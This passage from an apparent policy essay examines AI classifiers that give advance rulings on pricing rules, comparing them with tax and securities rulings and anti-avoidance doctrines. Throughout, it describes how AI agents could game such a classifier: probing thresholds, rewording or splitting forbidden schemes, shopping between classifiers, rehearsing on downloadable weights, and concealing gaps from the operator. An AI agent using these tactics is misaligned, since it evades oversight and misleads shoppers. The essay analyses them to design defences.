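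The simulated regulations also offer some support for testing first. In a system based on US drug patent law, the rules written to block the model's plans roughly followed the history of real reforms. The first limited how often a drug company could automatically delay a cheaper rival, as Congress did in 2003. Others restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules resembled bills that Congress has not passed. A regulator with such a tool might have acted years earlier, although the model may have learned about these reforms from its training data. Liu and colleagues caution that experts must check any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it.

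Loopholes are easier to find than to close properly. When Liu and colleagues extended five of their simulations to 100 rounds, new loopholes kept appearing. The airline system accumulated 65 loopholes and 54 new rules, partly because many of the rules banned a plan's wording but not its method. But the highest-scoring plan appeared by round 50 in all five systems, and scores then declined in most of them. New rules may therefore reduce what an agent can gain from loopholes, even if they never close them all.

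Researchers could test whether skill at finding loopholes helps agents or rule-makers more by using rules written after the models' training ended, so that the models could not rely on memory. A rule-maker's model would search for gaps and repair them, and then agents with the same amount of compute would search the repaired rules. How much the agents still gain while other people lose is a more useful measure than the number of loopholes they find. If that gain shrank over several rounds without the repairs blocking many lawful plans, testing the rules first would be working. If the agents kept finding equally profitable gaps, easy probing would give them the advantage.

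Real markets could also provide evidence. Each time an agent exploited a gap, the classifier's operator could record whether its own tests had already found it and how long it took to fix. An operator can change a written policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but that helps only if the operator learns about the gap, and an agent that profits from a gap has a strong incentive not to report it.

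## Limits on asking and on publishing answers

An agent that profits from a gap in the rules won't report it, but the operator can make gaps harder to find by limiting what agents ask and how much each answer reveals. Tax authorities and securities regulators have long limited both. Some of their limits work only because a request is slow and expensive, so those limits would be less effective for a classifier that answers in seconds.

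### Questions that officials won't answer

The IRS does not rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative versions of a plan. The company that wants to hand its paint factory to its shareholders must choose one version of the deal to ask about. The IRS gives no reason for this limit, but the limit keeps its lawyers from studying deals that will never happen. It also makes it slow and expensive to probe for a boundary. A taxpayer that wanted to ask about seven weeks, then six, then five would have to file three requests, each with its own fee, wait and declaration under penalties of perjury.

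SEC staff have a similar policy. Under the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, a letter must name every company and person involved and keep to the problem at hand instead of trying to cover everything that might happen later. Staff will not answer letters about hypothetical situations.

A requester could also hide a scheme by asking about its parts separately. The retailer's agent might ask whether the shop may charge $10 for coffee at six branches, and later whether it may print "was $10" after twelve weeks at that price. Neither question reveals the quiet-branch scheme. The IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on only part of an integrated transaction, but it makes exceptions. Proskauer's *Back in Business* (2026) describes the newest exception, which since May 2026 has let companies ask about a single significant issue in some corporate deals.

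The IRS asks for the names and taxpayer numbers of all interested parties, which lets officials connect one request with another. An applicant must also list any request on a similar issue that a related company has pending, and any preliminary meeting that a related company has had or scheduled. If a related company files another such request before the IRS has answered, the applicant must report that too. A corporate group therefore can't send the same question through several subsidiaries without telling the IRS.

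The IRS also won't ordinarily rule on the taxes of anyone other than the requester. A firm that sells tax schemes can't ask how a scheme would work for its customers, and a trade association can't ask on behalf of its members.

Every year the IRS also lists subjects on which it ordinarily won't rule, often because the answer depends too heavily on the facts. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) reports that the 2026 additions include estate tax matters and the question of when construction counts as begun for certain clean energy credits. The IRS can refuse other requests for lack of staff, but it then treats everyone who asks about the same issue alike. A classifier's operator could similarly list questions that a written description cannot settle, such as how shoppers understood a ticket. Because a published list reveals nothing about any particular plan,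 it avoids the hint that an author gets when their plan is refused individually.

IRS fees discourage repeated questions, though Congress based them on the average time and difficulty of each kind of request. Small taxpayers pay less than the standard $43,700, but *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* requires them to count the income of certain related people and companies when they claim the lower fee. Without this condition, a large business could pay the lower fee by asking through a small subsidiary.

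The IRS also declines most questions that the law already answers clearly. A classifier doesn't need this limit, because answering an easy question takes almost no time or compute.

### Refusing to help with avoidance

The UK tax authority, HMRC, calls its advance rulings clearances. It won't confirm in a clearance that the general anti-abuse rule, which cancels the tax advantages of abusive arrangements, does not apply to a plan. It also gives no assurances about arrangements that it considers tax avoidance. Such answers would show the designers of a scheme how far they could go, and might protect the resulting scheme.

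HMRC does give clearances under some narrower anti-avoidance provisions. If an application about a share exchange shows some avoidance, HMRC won't give clearance unless it is satisfied that avoidance is not a main purpose, according to *CG52632*, a page of its staff manual. The company can still go ahead with the exchange, and HMRC may investigate later. Tax Insider's *HMRC clearances* adds that HMRC refuses requests that are really for tax-planning advice.

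Even a refused application can be useful to HMRC. Its guidance page *ONSCG9810* warns staff that an application matching no known scheme could be the first example of a new one. Similarly, an agent that asks a classifier about a gap reveals that gap, even unintentionally, if somebody reads the log.

The policy also leaves some honest businesses without an answer, because a commercial plan can have a tax motive too. HMRC will still discuss commercial plans with big companies and rich people, and may tell them it doesn't consider a plan to be avoidance, but it mentions no such service for small businesses.

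A classifier could reply "no ruling" when a plan seemed to have no purpose except to satisfy the rule's wording. It could reasonably do so for the quiet-branch scheme, because few shops would otherwise raise a price only where hardly anyone buys. But the agent would learn from this reply that its plan looked suspicious. It could then invent a business reason, such as testing customers' sensitivity to price, and ask again.

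### Asking a second sage

An agent that gets a refusal from one classifier may take the same question to another. People do this with lawyers and accountants, and critics call it opinion-shopping. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, contains an early rule against it. If a sage has ruled something forbidden, the person who asked may not put the question to another sage and have him permit it. Sefaria's study sheet *הנשאל לחכם וטימא* includes an English translation of the passage.

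The Jewish Press' *Don't Tread On Me* (2018) explains that commentators disagreed about why one sage should not contradict another's ruling. Rashi thought that a contradictory ruling would dishonour the first sage. The Ran added that there should not appear to be two Torahs. The Ritva held that the first ruling gives the item itself a forbidden status, so another sage may still permit a similar item, whereas Rashi's concern for respect covers similar questions too.

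According to the medieval commentaries known as the Tosafot, a complete ban on asking a second sage would prevent the sages from discussing the case and correcting a mistake. *Don’t go shopping for the answer you want TB Avodah Zarah 7* (Greene, 2025) summarizes their answer, which is that the rule forbids only asking the second sage without disclosing the first ruling. The second sage should still not permit an item the first forbade unless he can show that the first was wrong, but he may forbid what the first allowed.

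This would suit a market with several classifiers. Second opinions are useful because nearly a third of refusals were mistaken in the earlier example based on Claude Code's error rates. A retailer could therefore ask a second classifier, as long as it attached the first ruling and the description that produced it. The first ruling might sway the second classifier, because past decisions strongly affected models' approvals in the experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues. To avoid this, the second classifier could rule once before seeing the first ruling and again afterwards.

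The Talmud also covers two sages who sit together and disagree. One view is to follow the greater sage, or the stricter one if neither is greater. The Talmud instead adopts the view that one follows the stricter sage on biblical law and the more lenient one on rabbinic law. A group of retailers could similarly follow the stricter classifier on food safety and the more lenient one on the layout of price tickets.

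### What publication gives everyone

Officials must also decide who else sees their answers. A rule dating from 1970, reproduced in eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, requires the SEC to make each no-action request and its reply public as soon as practicable after the staff respond. A company can ask for up to 120 days of confidentiality. If the staff refuse, the company has 30 days to withdraw its letter. A withdrawn letter gets no reply and is not made public.

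The IRS makes its letter rulings public after removing names and other identifying details. The applicant marks what it wants removed and can object if the IRS leaves something in. The applicant can also ask the IRS to delay the release if the transaction it asked about is not yet complete.

By statute, nobody may cite an IRS letter ruling as precedent unless regulations provide otherwise, so the IRS can answer one taxpayer without formally making a rule for all taxpayers. Givati argues that publication still makes the IRS more cautious about giving favourable answers.

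Publication also helps outsiders check whether an authority treats similar taxpayers alike. *Advance Tax Rulings in the System of Tax Administration* contrasts this with Russia, where tax offices give unpublished "reasoned opinions" to companies that let the authority monitor their taxes. The paper projected 573 participating companies for 2024, in a country with more than six million small and medium-sized businesses. Other companies can't request these opinions or read the ones participants receive.

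#### LuxLeaks and the case against secret rulings

Secret rulings can also harm other countries. If Luxembourg agrees to tax a company lightly, the company may move profits there from France, and the French authorities may never learn why. In the LuxLeaks disclosures of November 2014, journalists published the leaked Luxembourg tax agreements mentioned earlier, most of which PwC had obtained for its clients.

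In December 2015, EU governments adopted a directive requiring their tax authorities to automatically exchange information about cross-border rulings and advance pricing agreements from January 2017. French officials can now learn of a Luxembourg ruling that may affect French tax, but the public still can't read it.

Cobham's *Advance tax rulings*, published by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, argues that governments should publish all such rulings or abolish them, because secrecy lets a country keep respectable tax laws on paper while giving chosen companies special treatment. Secrecy also invites corruption, because one official can give away large sums without anyone noticing. One of Cobham's examples is a Dutch ruling that reportedly saved Procter & Gamble $169 million in tax. After a leak revealed the ruling in 2017, the Dutch government reviewed about 4,000 rulings and found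 that officials had issued 78 improperly, often on the signature of a single local inspector.

These figures don't show how much tax the Netherlands lost. The 78 rulings were about 2 per cent of those reviewed, and an improper signature does not prove that the tax was wrong. Cobham's rough estimate of $13 billion assumes that all 78 were as large as Procter & Gamble's, which Cobham calls heroic. Cobham also cites research on LuxLeaks in which companies with rulings paid lower effective tax rates. The rulings may have lowered their tax, or the companies that asked for rulings may already have been determined to pay less.

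Even so, the case against secrecy is strong. Several tax specialists who replied to Cobham thought advance certainty was useful but that governments should publish rulings with confidential details removed. A company that only wants certainty gains little from secrecy except protection for its commercial plans.

#### What publication teaches avoiders

A published answer can also help someone design a scheme. The 1974 share ruling was public, and PwC later exploited it in a way its issuer had no reason to expect. If a classifier wrongly permitted the quiet-branch scheme and its operator published the ruling, any retailer could copy the scheme.

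But retailers that share pricing software can copy a mistaken ruling even if it is never published, as in the earlier example where one successful wording spread to fifty shops. Publication would also show the mistake to shoppers, competitors and the operator, so it would do more harm than secrecy only if retailers copied the mistake faster than the operator corrected it. A delay before publication, like the SEC's 120 days, would give the operator time to test each favourable ruling with several descriptions of the same action and send doubtful rulings to a human panel.

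The operator should publish refusals as well as approvals. The IRS lets a company withdraw its request before the agency issues an adverse letter, so favourable answers are probably overrepresented in the public record. A retailer that could read only favourable rulings would have to guess which requests would be refused.

Removing names would hide little in this market, because dated coffee prices at particular branches can identify the shop. The operator could instead delay publication until the promotion ended, when competitors would already have seen the tickets. An official can also obey an instruction not to treat published rulings as precedents, but a model trained on thousands of them may follow their pattern without citing any.

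### One rule for the public and another for officials

An operator might prefer to tell agents less than it tells enforcers. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) is the best-known analysis of such an arrangement. It distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behaviour ("Let no man steal"), from decision rules, which guide how officials respond to that behaviour (an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves). Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only its own rules, and calls this acoustic separation.

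The separation could be useful when the law excuses people who commit a crime under threat. If everyone knew about the excuse, some people might give in to threats they could have resisted, and others might invent threats. If only judges knew, fear of punishment would still give people a reason to resist, and judges could still spare someone who had no real choice.

No legal system has soundproof rooms, but Dan-Cohen argues that vague or technical language can have a similar effect. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of judges who state boldly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse some ignorant defendants in terms that only lawyers understand. Dan-Cohen thinks this is compatible with the rule of law but leaves moral dilemmas.

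Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replied that American criminal law doesn't work this way and that it would be unjust if it did, because a vague prohibition makes people avoid lawful conduct that resembles the crime. Singer also argued that the separation ends when a court excuses a defendant in a published opinion, because the public can read it. Dan-Cohen answered that such rules are directed at professionals and stay in law libraries. That may be true of human readers, but an agent can search every published judgment before it acts.

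HMRC's staff manual contains a modern example of partial separation. *ONSCG9820*, a page on signs of avoidance, states that HMRC may reject an application whose main aim is a tax advantage. HMRC withholds the rest of the page under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

Suppose a group tried full separation for coffee tickets. The classifier tells agents that a price must last 84 days, but enforcers punish nobody whose price has lasted 43. A cautious retailer asks about 50 days, gets a refusal and waits another 34, which costs it about $4,900. A bolder retailer never asks, prints its ticket on day 50 and pays no penalty. Asking is now a disadvantage, and agents will soon notice that such tickets go unpunished. The group also loses the main benefit of using one model for both agents and enforcers, which is that a ruling predicts what enforcers will decide.

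#### Withholding scores and explanations

A milder form of secrecy is to apply one rule to everyone but return only "permitted" or "forbidden", without a score. This makes it harder for an agent to find a description that passes. Suppose an agent can phrase each of ten details in two ways, and each choice raises or lowers the score independently. With scores, the agent can find the best combination in 11 questions by changing one detail at a time. If it sees only verdicts and just one combination passes, it may have to try all 1,024.

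Hiding scores does not protect a simple threshold, since the agent that found the 43-day minimum in six questions used only verdicts. If the classifier is inconsistent, an agent may also be able to estimate a hidden score by repeating a question. If 14 of 20 answers are favourable, for example, the plan is close to the threshold but usually passes. The operator can prevent this by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the agent resubmits the same description, although the agent may need to change only a comma to get a new answer.

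Withholding explanations is harder on honest requesters. A retailer that doesn't know why the classifier refused its ticket can't fix the problem and has to ask more questions. IRS lawyers take a middle course by mentioning minor changes without redesigning the deal. A classifier could likewise report that prices at the other branches matter, without supplying a phrase that would change the verdict, and give its full reasoning only to auditors.

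Keeping detection methods secret is easier to defend than keeping the rule itself secret. A retailer needs to know how long a price must last, but it can make any honest decision without knowing which patterns in a query log make an operator suspicious.

### Applying the limits to a classifier

#### Identified requesters

The requester on record should be the retailer, not its agent, because one retailer can run a thousand agents. Someone at the retailer should also take responsibility for the facts, since the threat of a perjury charge would not deter software. A manager could sign one declaration covering all the queries the retailer's agents send, because signing every ticket would be impractical.

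A retailer could still ask through a contractor, or through a pricing-software company that serves fifty shops. The duty to disclose related companies' requests would cover a subsidiary but might not cover a contractor. A ban on asking about other people's plans would stop the software company, but also a shopper or rival who wanted to ask whether a ticket was lawful. Enforcers would therefore need a separate way to ask.

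#### Memory of related questions

A classifier with a record of past questions can detect when an agent resubmits the same plan in new words. It should compare facts such as the product code, branches and dates, because a reworded quiet-branch scheme still involves the same coffee at the same six shops. This resembles the Ritva's view that a ruling attaches to the item, and it has the same weakness, because the agent can propose the same scheme for a different product, such as tea.

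A broader rule, closer to Rashi's, would link all similar plans. It would catch the question about tea but also link thousands of ordinary tickets from any large chain, so a link should prompt a closer look instead of an automatic refusal. Memory is more reliable for joining the parts of a divided scheme, since both parts must eventually concern the same product and branches.

The IRS's ban on asking about alternative plans makes less sense for a classifier. A retailer that hasn't chosen between four, eight and twelve weeks has an honest reason to ask about all three. If the operator lets it submit them together, the log will record that it was comparing them. A ban would only encourage the retailer to ask about each one separately and pretend it was final.

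#### A charge for each question

A flat charge per question can't deter agents that keep rewording a forbidden plan without also deterring honest requesters. If each new wording has a 2 per cent chance of winning approval for a $20,000 promotion, each question is worth up to $400 to the agent. A charge high enough to stop that agent would also stop every retailer whose ticket was worth a few dollars.

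A rising charge works better. Suppose the first question about a plan is free, the second costs $1, and the price doubles after that. An honest retailer that needs six questions to find the minimum number of days pays $31. The searcher stops after ten questions, because the eleventh would cost $512. If its attempts are independent, ten give it about an 18 per cent chance of finding a mistake, compared with 64 per cent for 50.

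The charge works only if the operator can link the questions. A searcher that spreads 50 wordings over 50 accounts that appear unrelated pays nothing. The charge also deters small businesses more than large ones. A chain that expects $2 million from the promotion would ask 17 questions before stopping, while a small shop might not pay even $31 to clarify a minor discount. The operator could scale the charge to the retailer's income and count related companies together, as the IRS does for its lower fees.

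#### Weights that anyone can download

All these limits work only if agents must go through the operator. Some classifiers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, have weights that anyone can download, so a retailer can run the model on its own computer. It can then ask thousands of questions without giving its name, paying or leaving a record, and see any scores the model produces. Afterwards, it can send the official classifier only the description that got the ruling it wanted.

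Private access also has benefits. A small shop can check its tickets for little more than the cost of electricity, and no retailer has to reveal its plans to a system its competitors use. Keeping the weights secret would protect only partially anyway, because an agent can practise on another model that makes many of the same mistakes.

If the classifier can be downloaded, the operator can instead limit which rulings protect the requester. A retailer could test plans privately as often as it liked, but enforcers would honour only a ruling from the official channel, given to a named requester that had disclosed earlier refusals. The retailer could still perfect its description in private, so the operator would also need a check that is harder to rehearse for, such as a human panel that reviews a random sample of permitted tickets against sales records. To deter the $20,000 promotion, the panel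 would have to catch more than one misleading ticket in five. It could do this with fewer reviews if it concentrated on price rises that covered only some branches.

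## Rules that look past the wording to the purpose

Limiting agents' requests for rulings makes gaps in the rules harder to find, but enforcers still need a way to respond when an agent finds one. Many legal systems have an anti-avoidance rule, which denies a benefit to arrangements that meet the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. Lawmakers adopted such rules after companies got around precise ones.

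### Precise rules as instructions for avoidance

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan interviewed British lawyers, accountants and regulators about creative compliance in company accounts. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on that work and on research into tax. McBarnet found that exact definitions and thresholds were especially useful to avoiders, because a lawyer could design something to fall just outside them. For example, British employers had to pay national insurance, a payroll tax, on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms paid large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. When the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms paid the bonuses in fine wine instead.

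McBarnet and Whelan's best-known example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its group accounts. Under the *Companies Act 1985*, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Suppose A wanted to borrow £100 million for a risky takeover without showing the debt to its shareholders:

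1. A set up B with two classes of shares, each making up half of the total. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares, so A did not own more than half.
2. A and the bank each appointed two of B's four directors, so A did not control the composition of the board.
3. Each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one, so A won every disagreement by four votes to two.
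4. B borrowed the £100 million and made the takeover, and the debt stayed out of A's group accounts.

The authorities had accidentally helped the users of orphan subsidiaries. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors of the food company Argyll for including in its accounts a company that they controlled in practice but had not finished buying. The government then issued a statement that companies must follow the exact definitions. Users of orphan subsidiaries later cited the case and the statement to argue that the law *required* them to leave B out.

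Parliament responded in 1989 with a broader definition, under which B was a subsidiary if A had a "participating interest" in it and actually exercised control over it. The drafters refused to explain these words further because any explanation would help companies avoid the rule. Companies then used the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two of them each owned half of B and claimed that neither controlled it, which kept B's debts out of both companies' group accounts.

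A classifier's working rule of 43 days at $10 is easy to follow and check, but a retailer can satisfy it without giving shoppers a real discount. "More than half of the equity" has the same weakness.

### Substance over form

American courts have long judged such plans by what a transaction actually does. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares personally. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But shareholders could receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization". On September 18 Gregory created a new company, Averill. Three days later the old company transferred the 1,000 shares to Averill, which issued its own shares to Gregory. On September 24 Averill dissolved and passed the 1,000 shares to Gregory, who sold them.

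The plan matched the statute's definition of a reorganization, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court held that it was not a reorganization within the statute's intent, because Averill never did any other business and nobody meant it to. The Court also affirmed that taxpayers may lawfully reduce or avoid taxes, so Gregory's wish to save tax was not the problem.

Congress wrote this approach into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the "economic substance doctrine" is relevant, a transaction passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

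- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect.

Before 2010, some courts accepted either condition alone. A taxpayer who fails the test now loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. The taxpayer must disclose it with the tax return, according to National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025). The article also describes the penalty as strict liability, so an honest belief in the transaction is no defence.

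#### An eye surgeon's insurance company

The US Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) shows how judges decide what a transaction was for. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own medical businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers could choose favourable tax treatment if their annual premiums stayed under a cap, which was $1.2 million for most of the period.

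Patel claimed to need the insurance, but over four years the businesses paid just over $4.5 million to Patel's own insurers while still buying ordinary cover for many of the same risks, for between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Patel's assistant emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". An adviser wrote the business plan after Patel had decided to go ahead. About half of each premium went into a shared pool, and much of that money came back within a year. The court upheld the penalties, including the higher rate for two of the years.

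The court also had to interpret the word "relevant". It held that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply the two conditions, by examining how courts used the doctrine before 2010. Earlier courts had applied it to similar insurance arrangements, so it was relevant to Patel's. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the Tax Court followed this decision in May 2026 and upheld a 40 per cent penalty against the owner of a metal-coating business.

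#### Four steps or one plan

The outcome of a much larger case depended on whether judges should examine each step of a plan or the plan as a whole. A 2017 law taxed American companies on most of their foreign subsidiaries' earnings and let them deduct certain dividends from those subsidiaries. Congress meant the two provisions to work together, but the tax applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year.

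The telecoms company Liberty Global designed a plan called Project Soy around this mismatch. Over four days in December 2018, it rearranged a Belgian business in three steps that created about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth step, it sold its stake in the business to its British parent before the year ended. The paper earnings were not taxed, but they let Liberty Global treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it. It claimed a refund of nearly $110 million.

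In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps of Project Soy did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued that the doctrine wasn't relevant because the steps were ordinary business choices, such as forming a corporation, and complied with the tax code. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two to one. The majority treated Project Soy as a single transaction because its steps were so closely linked. It reasoned that lawyers could otherwise protect any scheme by adding a few ordinary steps.

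Judge Eid, who dissented, would have examined the individual steps. Eid read the older cases to mean that the doctrine helps courts interpret words that depend on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". A company that deducts a loss must really have lost something. But Congress also lets companies make some choices purely for tax reasons, and Eid thought that judging a plan by whether Congress intended its result gave the government "a blank check".

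In August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), with three judges dissenting. The two courts therefore still define relevance differently. In *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand on Economic Substance*, the accounting firm BDO suggests that the difference may matter less than it seems, since the government won both cases, and expects the IRS to use the doctrine more aggressively.

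### General rules in Britain and Canada

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, applies to abusive arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a plan unreasonable must still let it stand if others could reasonably disagree. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an attempt to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

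Before HMRC can apply the rule, it must get an opinion on the arrangement from three members of an advisory panel, all from outside the tax authority. HMRC can go ahead even if they find the arrangement reasonable, but a court must take their opinion into account.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. The rule now covers a transaction if getting a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, rather than only if it was the primary purpose. A significant lack of economic substance now counts towards a finding of abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit and gave the tax authority three more years to reassess undisclosed transactions.

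The penalty matters because a rule that only cancels the benefit leaves avoiders with little to lose. Suppose a scheme would save $1 million in tax. If the authority defeats it and there is no penalty, the taxpayer pays the $1 million it owed anyway, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If r is the penalty as a share of the tax, and q is the chance that the authority finds and defeats the scheme, the taxpayer expects to gain

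(1 − q) × $1 million − q × r × $1 million

This is negative only if q is greater than 1/(1 + r). Leaving aside fees and interest, the results are:

| Rule | Penalty | Chance of defeat needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Canada before 2024 | None | 100% |
| United States, disclosed | 20% | 83% |
| Canada now | 25% | 80% |
| United States, undisclosed | 40% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 60% | 63% |

Even the British penalty would not deter a taxpayer who cared only about money and expected to get away with a scheme half the time.

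The amount of avoidance these rules prevent is hard to measure, because companies rarely announce that they have dropped a scheme and governments often change several rules at once. McBarnet and Whelan instead counted how often a regulator used its new powers. From 1991 a British panel could challenge company accounts that followed specific rules but did not give "a true and fair view". Ten years later, it had never used the "true and fair" principle against creative compliance. It had used a separate requirement, to report the substance of transactions, only once, against a small company.

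This could mean that companies had stopped trying, but McBarnet doubted it because others in the field still described some companies' practices as "sailing close to the wind". The panel had reason to be cautious, since it could lose in court and encourage imitators, and its chairman called its powers draconian.

Less tax avoidance does not always benefit society. Hashimzade notes that vague standards may push investors out of tax shelters and into less productive businesses that generate less tax.

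### When to decide what a rule means

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people who want to obey them and for the courts. Kaplow concludes that rules make most sense for common, similar cases, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone uses the result.

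Suppose it costs $1,000,000 to write a rule that sets an exact minimum period for every kind of grocery, and $50,000 to write a standard that requires only a "reasonable period". Suppose also that checking a ticket costs $5 under the rule and $100 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall if shops print more than 10,000 tickets. But if a classifier cuts the cost of checking a ticket to one cent under both, the standard is $950,000 cheaper however many tickets there are. A classifier therefore weakens the main economic reason for writing detailed rules, as long as its judgments are accurate.

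But an advance ruling also changes when the standard gets a specific meaning. If the classifier permits a ticket after 43 days, the retailer that asked has an exact rule, while its competitors still have only the phrase "reasonable period". The retailer's agent can then work on that rule the way A's lawyers worked on the definition of a subsidiary.

McBarnet saw the same thing happen to broad principles when companies demanded guidance on how officials would apply them, then treated the guidance as new rules. People also often asked British tax officials informally about "no-names" transactions. The officials disliked answering but valued learning what avoiders were planning. An Australian review called for the government to clarify its general anti-avoidance rule without "mapping the minefield". McBarnet says this request restates the problem.

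Braithwaite (2002), whom Hashimzade cites, argues that in complicated and changing fields, non-binding rules backed by binding principles are likely to work better than the reverse. A classifier could tell retailers that 43 days is usually enough for coffee, but that the old price must always be one that shoppers in general really faced. Honest retailers could then plan around the 43 days, but an agent could not use that number to get around the principle.

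### Objections to judging by purpose

#### Punishment without warning

Supporters of Liberty Global's request for a rehearing objected that vague anti-avoidance rules punish people who had no fair warning. The American Forest & Paper Association argued, according to Conventus Law's summary of its brief, that taxpayers who rely in good faith on the words of the tax code cannot predict when a court will set those words aside, yet face strict penalties when one does. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026) called the doctrine "a dangerous tool" and complained that the IRS had refused to set guidelines for using it.

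The surprise is often smaller than this suggests, because people who design elaborate schemes usually know they are taking a risk. Liberty Global's executives knew that the government could close the gap retroactively, and their final plan was the sixteenth version. Patel formed a second insurance company after a relative who was a tax lawyer warned that such companies would probably face closer scrutiny.

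That reply doesn't help an honest business with an unusual plan. The British test protects it better, because a plan passes if people could reasonably disagree about it. A classifier could also warn such a business before it acts, which would answer much of the objection. But the classifier would have to judge purpose as well as wording, and HMRC, for example, won't confirm in advance that its general rule does not apply.

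#### Power for officials

Eid's "blank check" complaint is about discretion as well as uncertainty. If purpose can override the text, whoever decides the purpose has a lot of power. D'Amato (1983), whom Hashimzade also cites, warned that prejudice or corruption can most easily influence officials when a case could go either way.

The people who choose the classifier's model and write its instructions would hold much of this power. If they described the purpose of the "was" price rule as "protecting shoppers", a strict model could forbid almost any advertisement. A narrower purpose, such as preventing shoppers from believing they are saving money when they are not, would let it forbid less. An outside panel, like the British one, could review any ruling that used purpose to forbid what the wording allowed.

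#### The case for following the words

Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, defends decisions that follow a rule's wording even when the result seems wrong. Schauer argues that a rule works by excluding facts that a sensitive judge would otherwise consider, so anyone who objects to that exclusion is objecting to rules as such.

Schauer's example is a Vermont state senator who tried to file an election petition at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the deadline. The senator claimed he was late because the clerk's office had mistakenly told him to bring the petition in person. The clerk refused it anyway, saying "I have no intention of breaking the law, not for Jesus Christ himself". If clerks were allowed to excuse late petitions for good reasons, they could also use that discretion to favor their friends.

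Schauer defends formalism on the ground that rules limit the damage a poor decision-maker can do. He accepts that they also prevent a good one from doing better, and he doesn't claim that formalism is always right. His defence is a strong argument for binding a classifier to checkable facts, because a model that judges purpose freely is easier to persuade with a good story.

A rule's purpose can also become an excuse for breaking it. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021) used interviews and online focus groups, and found people who had broken Britain's Covid lockdown rules but believed they had respected the rules' aims. The government had encouraged this by telling people to use common sense. A pricing agent could print a forbidden ticket and argue that no shopper would be misled. The group could prevent this by using purpose only to narrow what the wording allows.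 Some discounts that seem lawful would then remain forbidden until somebody changed the text. For example, if the text required twelve weeks at one price before a discount, the agent could not discount strawberries after a month.

#### Broad principles can be gamed too

McBarnet supports broad principles but doubts that they can end creative compliance. In *Ramsay*, British judges in the 1980s struck down a tax scheme partly because its circular transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes and spread the steps over a longer period. Some companies met the demand for "true and fair" accounts by putting the true position in the notes and leaving the misleading numbers in place, although banks and analysts relied on those numbers.

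McBarnet therefore concludes that attitudes must change as well as laws. People and their advisers would have to treat the law as a legitimate policy instead of a "game of words". McBarnet admits this is difficult, and the paper gives no tested way to change attitudes.

An AI agent's attitude to a rule comes partly from its instructions. A retailer could tell its agent to make sure every advertised saving is real, rather than to find the cheapest lawful way to show a "was" price. Developers can also try to train agents to respect a rule's purpose, whereas governments can't train tax lawyers that way. But, as Baum and colleagues argued, good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that an agent respects a rule when nobody is watching.

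### A coffee page that nobody visits

Suppose a retailer sells coffee on its website for $8, and the classifier usually accepts 43 days at a higher price. The retailer's agent makes a plan:

1. Create a second page that offers the same coffee for $10, with no link from any menu, search result or advertisement.
2. Leave it up for 43 days while the ordinary page goes on selling the coffee for $8.
3. Change the ordinary page to read "was $10, now $8".

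During the 43 days, twelve people find the second page and one of them buys. On the ordinary page, 9,000 people buy at $8.

If the agent asks only about the third step, it can truthfully write that the shop offered the coffee at $10 for 43 days in a row. A classifier that judges this step by the rule's wording will permit it. The other two steps look even more innocent, because a shop may create a page and set its own prices. Only someone who considers all three steps together can see that 9,000 of 9,001 buyers paid $8 and that the "discount" changes nothing.

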